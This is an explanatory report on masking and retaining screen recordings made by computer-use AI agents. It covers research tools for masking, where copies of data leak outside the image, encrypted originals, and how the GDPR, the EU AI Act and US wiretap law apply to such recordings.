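*MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of asking a person for consent, besides showing or masking the screen. Its program runs on a computer that the user or company controls. It chooses among the three options by consulting stored rules about the user's role, the task and the recipient, since an amount that belongs in an expense claim may need hiding when it appears as a bank balance.

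On 832 reconstructed screens, MaskClaw chose the right action 71.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% for pattern matching. For 19.6% of the screens that needed masking, it chose another action, and it asked for consent in only 37.7% of the cases that called for it. In a separate check of the masked images, 73.3% passed. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent could complete its task after masking, so MaskClaw's effect on task completion can't be compared with CAPED's.

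### Revealing a hidden area

Sometimes the agent needs something that a mask covers. CAPED marks each covered picture with an eye icon. If the agent tries to act on a covered area, the program can pause the action and ask the user whether to reveal it. If the user agrees, CAPED shows the original for that action only and then covers it again. If the user refuses, CAPED blocks the action and the agent has to find another way. The program logs these events. For the invoice agent, an entry could read:

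```
reveal requested    14:02:48.30
area                (760, 390), 240 × 32, [ACCOUNT_1]
reason              request 035 clicks on this area
decided by          m.khan
decision            approved for one action
covered again       14:02:55.10
```

The entry records the area and the decision without repeating the account number. A later reviewer can also see from it that the model received the number, which the masked screenshots before and after would not show. Covering the area again protects later screenshots but can't undo the earlier disclosure to the provider.

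This feature is almost untested. The logs from Shen and colleagues contain only three requests to reveal a masked area, all approved automatically, and the researchers found no case where revealing the area clearly helped the agent. The agent had no training or instructions on the eye icon. If requests came often enough, real users might start to approve them all without reading them.

### The same data outside the image

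A cover on the screenshot hides only one copy of the data. If the agent enters a supplier's account number, the record may contain it in several other places:

```
screenshot           [covered]
accessibility tree   text box "Account number", value "00417752"
page events          new value 58: "00417752"
typed text           type 00417752
network log          account=00417752
model's words        "I will enter account 00417752."
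```

The number may also appear in the clipboard record, a downloaded file or the harness's summary of earlier steps. ScreenLeak's third test suggests that the model's own words need particular attention. The agents often repeated the names of people and companies they had seen, but they didn't repeat API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service.

For web pages, the recorder should decide once whether to mask each element and apply that decision everywhere. If element 58 is private, the recorder can cover its area in the image and remove its value from the tree, the page events and the typed text. It can then search the network log and the model's words for the same value, including in other formats such as `0041 7752`. Each copy should get the same label, `[ACCOUNT_1]`, so that a reviewer can still see that the browser sent the same number the agent typed.

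If screen captures are masked before the model receives them, the agent may have to type a value it has never seen. The model can request `type [ACCOUNT_1]`, and the harness then substitutes the real number. The log of requests contains only the placeholder, but a recorder in the operating system captures the real keystrokes and needs its own masking.

### When the masked data is in dispute

Suppose the supplier's note on invoice 4471 named the person who agreed to the difference, and that person now denies agreeing. If the recorder blacked out all names before storage, the recording can't settle the dispute. It also can't settle a claim by the supplier that the payment went to the wrong account if the account number is masked in every image.

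The alternative is to give reviewers a masked copy and keep the original in encrypted form, with access for only a few people:

| Situation | Irreversible masking | Masked copy and encrypted original |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the archive | The thief gets masked images | The same, unless the thief also gets the keys |
| The masked value is in dispute | The recording can't settle it | Authorised people can open the original |
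| The masking program covered too much | The evidence is lost | The company can correct the copy |
| The masking program missed a name | The name is readable | The name is readable in the copy |
| A court wants the unprocessed file | The company doesn't have it | The company can produce it |
| Storage | One copy | Up to two copies |

Keeping the original image recoverable can take little extra storage. The recorder can encrypt only the masked patches and store them with the masked image, since the two together restore the original. The hash chain should include both, plus the positions of the patches, so that an outsider can later check that nobody changed the hidden data.

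Encryption helps only if the keys are stored outside the recording system. The company could use a separate key for each run and require two people and a written reason to use it. Deleting a run's key makes the original unreadable even in write-once storage, where the company can't delete the file itself.

GUIGuard-Bench restricts access in a similar way. It publishes 121 of its real runs and keeps the other 120 private. Outside researchers can have a model tested on the private runs, but they receive only overall scores, not the screenshots.

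The recorder should destroy passwords and one-time codes at once, because they are hardly ever needed to settle a dispute. Notifications are less clear-cut. A message about sick leave has nothing to do with the invoice, but if it was in the screenshot that the model received, it was part of the input to the decision. A notification can also contain a planted instruction. The company could keep the notification encrypted until the invoice has passed reconciliation and then delete the key.

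If the operator masks the screen before the model receives it, the log must keep the masked image unchanged, because that image is what the model observed. The original is still useful because it shows what the mask hid. If a misplaced mask covered the warning "Amount differs from purchase order", a reviewer would need the original to see that the warning was on the page, and the masked image to see that the model never received it.

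## Data protection law and the retention of recordings

Masked recordings usually still contain personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal reason for keeping each recording and to set a time for deleting it (European Union, 2016).

Suppose an online shop in Spain charged a customer, Anna Weber, twice. An employee, Khan, tells an agent to refund €40 through her account page. The stored session shows four people:

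| Person | What the recording contains |
|---|---|
| Weber, the customer | Her address, her orders, the refund, and a note that she missed a delivery because she was in hospital |
| Khan, the user | Khan's login and instruction, and the time Khan took to confirm the refund |
| Weber's neighbour | A name and house number, because the neighbour accepts her parcels |
| A colleague of Khan's | A chat notification about sick leave |

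Regulators have published little about agents so far. The most detailed European guide is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. Pliauškaitė, of the privacy association IAPP, calls it the first of its kind. It warns that an agent's logs may contain data about people who had no part in the task, such as a neighbour. The UK regulator, the ICO, published a report on possible futures for agents in January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, that report isn't formal guidance, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, promised guidelines for 2026 on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. The European Commission has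 also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Controller and processors

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the shop is the controller. The browser host that stores the video and the model provider that receives the screenshots are normally processors, and Article 28 requires a contract with each.

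A provider that uses the screenshots for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The AEPD expects the original controller to check whether the terms allow such use before choosing the service. If a contractor runs the agent for the shop, the shop usually remains the controller and the contractor becomes a processor.

A person who uses an agent for their own household shopping generally falls outside the GDPR, but the company that provides the agent doesn't.

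### Legal basis

If an agent does exactly what an employee used to do with the same data, the AEPD sees no need for a new legal basis. That would cover the refund. A stored recording of the screen is extra processing, though, and the shop has to justify it under Article 6. Different uses of one recording can need different justifications:

| Purpose | Likely basis | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making the refund | Contract with Weber, Article 6(1)(b) | Covers what the agent needs to see, but hardly a stored video |
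| Finding faults and settling disputes | Legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) | The interests of the people on the screen may outweigh the shop's |
| Keeping logs that a law requires | Legal obligation, Article 6(1)(c) | Covers only what that law requires |
| Training a new model | A separate assessment, including Article 6(4) on new purposes | Having the archive already is no justification |

Consent is a poor legal basis for the whole recording. The neighbour has no contact with the shop, and anyone who does consent may withdraw that consent at any time.

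To rely on legitimate interests, the shop must show that it has a clear purpose, that it needs the recording for that purpose, and that the effect on people doesn't outweigh the purpose. The four frames around each refund should pass this test more easily than continuous video, because they provide the evidence needed for the most likely dispute and show fewer people.

The AEPD also distinguishes a risk from an effect that is certain. A leak of the archive is a risk, which encryption reduces. But recording all of a person's communications affects that person even if nobody steals a file, and the controller may have to change the processing itself to keep this effect proportionate, which for screen recordings means capturing less.

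### Minimisation and health data

Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether one employee is on the guest list for an event. Asking the organiser about that one name avoids downloading the list and exposing every guest. Similarly, the agent can open Weber's account by its number instead of searching for "Weber" and capturing a page of other customers. Running the agent in a browser profile without Khan's chat program keeps the sick leave off the screen. Both measures take less work and are more reliable than masking the images afterwards.

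To make an agent's work traceable, the same guide recommends recording the information each reasoning process used, the sources and services it consulted, and its inputs and outputs. It also suggests keeping whatever someone would need to repeat a decision. It eases the conflict by recommending that shared components, such as the model, log only the source and type of each request, while the controller keeps the content in a separate log for each activity. This leaves fewer copies of the content, but the shop's own log may still be very detailed.

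Weber's hospital stay and the colleague's sick leave are health data, which Article 9 prohibits the shop from processing unless an exception applies. It isn't settled how this applies to a screenshot that contains health data by accident. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the prohibition. A screenshot fits this description rather well. The EU authorities' 2020 guidelines on cameras are more lenient and apply Article 9 to video only when someone uses it to deduce sensitive facts. An operator that runs text recognition on every frame and makes the result searchable would find it harder to rely on those guidelines.

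Article 9(2)(f) allows processing that is necessary for legal claims. This could cover Weber's session once she disputes the refund, but it's a weak reason for storing health data from every session in case somebody complains.

### Notice, security and impact assessment

Articles 13 and 14 require the shop to tell people why it uses their data, who receives the data, and how long the shop keeps it or how it sets that period. If screenshots go to another company's generative AI service, the AEPD expects the shop to inform both its customers and the employees who use the agent. A privacy notice that mentions only "automated tools" wouldn't tell Weber that pictures of her account go to a model provider and then stay in an archive. The shop may not have to inform the neighbour directly if doing so would take disproportionate effort, but it should still publish the information.

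Article 32 requires security that suits the risk. If the recordings leak, as the developers' screenshots in PixelLeak did, the shop generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. It must also estimate how many people the leak affects, which it can't do well unless it knows who appears in the recordings.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to pose a high risk. The AEPD doesn't think every agent reaches this threshold, but it advises controllers to review any existing assessment when they add an agent. A fleet of 1,000 agents that captures customer accounts every five seconds very probably needs an assessment, given the scale and the chance of recording health data.

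### Finding one person in many recordings

Weber can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15. Article 12 gives the shop one month to respond, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests. The copy is free unless the shop can show that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

Watching the archive for her name would be hopeless, so the shop needs an index. A workable search would go like this:

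1. Search the saved page text, accessibility trees and network logs for her account number, email address and name. The matches give the run and the time.
2. Run text recognition on images that have no matching text record, such as scanned letters.
3. Remove matches for other people called Anna Weber.
4. Extract the relevant frames and cover the other people in them.

Suppose the search finds three runs on her account and 41 in which her name appeared in a list of customers. The shop probably doesn't have to hand over 44 videos. In another 2023 ruling, the Court of Justice held that a "copy" means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, which sometimes requires whole documents but often doesn't. The shop could usually give her just her row and the date from each of the 41 lists, but for the three runs it should include enough of the screen to make the refund understandable.

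Under Article 11, a controller need not collect extra data just to identify someone. The shop can hardly rely on this against Weber, because she can supply her account number. The exemption may apply to the neighbour if the recording shows only "leave parcels at number 14".

Weber may also want to know who opened her account. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that customers can learn when and why staff consulted their data. They normally can't learn the employees' names unless they need them to exercise their rights. The shop would therefore give her the time and purpose of the agent's visit and redact Khan's login. Khan has data protection rights too, and the AEPD notes that an access request may cover an employee's prompts.

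### Erasing a person and keeping evidence

Erasure is harder because one frame can contain all four people. If the neighbour's deletion request succeeds, the shop should delete the neighbour's data without destroying its evidence of the refund. It could do this if the masking program encrypted its stored patches with a separate key for each person in each run. With one key for the whole run, the shop would have to keep everyone's hidden data or lose all of it. The shop must also get its processors to delete their copies.

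Article 17(3) allows a controller to refuse erasure where it needs the data for a legal claim or a legal obligation. If Weber disputes the refund, the shop can keep the recording of her session, but the dispute doesn't justify keeping every recording from that day. The shop should record which dispute the hold is for and set a date to review it. Other people's data that is irrelevant to the dispute should still be deleted on schedule.

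Weber may also need the recording for a legal claim, and Article 18 lets her ask the shop to keep it even if the shop no longer needs it. The program that deletes old recordings must therefore be able to exempt one person's recordings at short notice.

### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act has the opposite effect for systems it classes as high-risk. Making refunds probably isn't a high-risk use, but assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The shop's agent would be doing that if it also assessed whether Weber could be trusted to pay in instalments.

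Article 12 then requires the system to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs that are under its control. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page with the text of the Act, contains the matching duty for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that builds its own agent around another firm's model can be both provider and deployer.

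These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It's unclear whether replacing the model behind an agent would count as a significant change.

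The 180-day deletion period in the earlier storage estimate would be slightly too short, because six months is always at least 181 days.

The shop can comply with both the GDPR's storage limit and the Act's minimum retention period. The Act legally obliges the shop to keep the required logs, and that obligation is its basis for keeping them. The GDPR sets no fixed period that would let the shop delete them after a week. The Act gives the shop no reason to keep everything else it recorded, so the shop needs to know which parts of a recording are "logs".

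### Do logs have to include images?

The wording of the European Commission's *Article 12* suggests that logs don't generally have to include input data. It defines logs as the "automatic recording of events" and lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those contents include the input data that led to a match. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an independent copy that shows the new dates, has the same wording.

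The article's purpose supports logging more detail. Logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and they must help people identify risks and monitor the system. A list of click coordinates meets neither requirement. For example, if the agent refused to let Weber pay in instalments after reading a scanned payslip, a reviewer couldn't tell from a log without the payslip whether the agent had misread her income.

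The Act is better read as requiring a traceable account of events without prescribing its format, and Article 12 does not require continuous video. For an ordinary web form, resolved actions and the page text should usually be enough. If the decision depended on something that exists only as an image, the operator should keep that image or an equally reliable copy of its content.

Article 26(6) covers the logs that the system "automatically generated", so if an agent writes a screenshot into every log entry, the six-month minimum may apply to all of those images. For the example fleet, keeping the image taken before each action for 184 days instead of 35 would increase storage from 40 TB to about 212 TB. An operator could reasonably keep debugging images in a separate store with its own purpose and deletion date, as long as the log is traceable without them.

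Since the amendments, the EU's AI Office can also require an operator to keep the data the Office needs to check compliance. This power mainly applies to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include an AI company's own browser agent.

### When the recording monitors an employee

In December 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance of its employees. Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that software on home workers' computers recorded them as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use. Cameras also recorded video and sound continuously in work and break areas. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the software classified websites as productive or unproductive and regularly took screenshots, which the CNIL considered contrary to data minimisation. The fine covered all these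 practices, so it doesn't show what the CNIL would have fined the company for the screenshots alone.

The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined a small company for monitoring its employees. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the provisions involved, which concern data minimisation, legal basis, notice, security and impact assessment. An agent's operator must also address all of these. The CNIL withheld the company's name, but Privacy Laws & Business' *France* explains that the regulator published the decision partly to inform other employees who might face such monitoring.

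An agent's recording has a different purpose, but it can collect much the same data about Khan:

| Arrangement | What the shop learns about Khan |
|---|---|
| The agent works on a remote machine | When Khan started the run and confirmed the refund |
| The agent works on Khan's computer, with recording only during runs | Also Khan's open windows and messages, and anything Khan does during the run |
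| The recorder stays on between runs | Most of Khan's working day |
| Managers rank staff by how fast they confirm refunds | Khan's performance, even without a single image |

In the second arrangement, if Khan keeps using the computer while the agent works, the shop also records Khan's activity. This is monitoring, even if the shop cares only about the agent. Running the agent on a remote machine avoids most of this. The shop still needs a record of Khan's confirmation to show whether a person approved the refund, and the AEPD lists preventing abuse by employees among the reasons for traceability. The shop can limit the use of this record to investigations and forbid its use in performance reviews. National employment law may add further conditions, such as talks with a works council.

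Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Software that uses AI to evaluate workers' performance can be high-risk, so analysing old agent recordings for that purpose could create new duties.

OpenAI's Computer History, a feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac, records the user directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, reports that it logs clicks, keystrokes, shortcuts and app switches, and turns them into a memory that ChatGPT can search. It takes no screenshots, unlike Chronicle, the feature it replaced. OpenAI, quoted by 9to5Mac, describes it as opt-in, with controls to exclude apps and to review or delete the history. In business accounts, an administrator must enable it and each user must agree separately.

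Leaving out images avoids capturing notifications that only appear on the screen, but keystrokes can still contain private messages. The memory files are unencrypted text that any program running under the same Mac account can read, presumably including an agent. When Computer History launched in August 2026, it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI made it available there on 20 August, switched off by default, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe*.

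### How long providers keep screenshots

A controller has to count its providers' copies when it tells people how long it keeps their data. The published periods cover quite different things:

| Product | Material | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn | The agent's screenshots and browsing history | Until the user deleted the chat, then up to 90 days |
| ChatGPT app for Mac | Screenshots that the user takes in a chat | The same as other uploaded files |
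| Computer History | Raw events, without images | 48 hours on the Mac |
| Copilot Studio | Advanced logs, with screenshots unless the customer excludes them | 7 days by default, adjustable by the customer |
| Anthropic's computer use tool | Screenshots in the operator's environment | The operator decides |

OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* gives the rule for pictures the user chooses to take in the Mac app. That rule may not apply to screenshots an agent sends through OpenAI's developer service. Similarly, an operator's control over its own files doesn't determine how long Anthropic keeps the requests that contained them. The contract has to specify the retention period in both cases.

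If the shop deletes its images after 35 days but a provider keeps its copies for another 90, the shop can't tell Weber in its notice that the images are kept for only 35 days. A contract under which the provider stores nothing solves this problem, but the shop then loses an outside copy that could be used to check whether someone altered its own record.

### Wiretap suits in the United States

The US has no general federal law like the GDPR. People who object to session recording have often sued under wiretap laws, many of them older than the web. In a typical case, an online shop adds a vendor's script that records visitors' clicks and typing, much as rrweb does. A visitor then claims that the vendor eavesdropped on a conversation between the visitor and the shop. California's wiretap law allows damages of $5,000 per violation.

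Courts disagree about the vendor's role. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California compared the vendor's software to a tape recorder used by the website's operator, who can't eavesdrop on their own conversation. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge of the same court viewed a vendor as more like an outsider listening in if it was able to use the data for its own purposes.

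State laws also differ. In *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts* (2022), a federal appeals court found that Pennsylvania's law has no general exemption for someone who receives a communication directly. In a 2024 case about hospital websites, Massachusetts' highest court decided that the state's wiretap law doesn't clearly cover web browsing.

In August 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed *Popa v. Microsoft*, a suit over recordings of visits to a pet supply shop's website. The visitor hadn't identified any private or embarrassing information in the recording, so the court found that she hadn't shown the harm required to sue in federal court, and it didn't decide whether the recording was lawful.

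Most of this reasoning doesn't apply to an operator that records its own agent. When the agent visits a payments portal, the operator is a party to the communication through its browser, and federal law generally lets a party record it. The shop also already stores the information on Weber's account page, so displaying it to an agent doesn't intercept a message from her.

The operator's position is weaker if the browser host may use the recordings to improve its own products, because the host then resembles the vendor in *Javier*. It is also weaker if the agent chats with a person at another company who doesn't know about the recording, in a state that requires everyone's consent. And if the agent works on Khan's screen, it may capture a message from Khan's doctor, although neither the employer nor the agent is part of that conversation. A court would still have to decide whether taking a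 screenshot of a delivered message counts as intercepting it, but the recording could easily contain the private details that were missing in *Popa v. Microsoft*.
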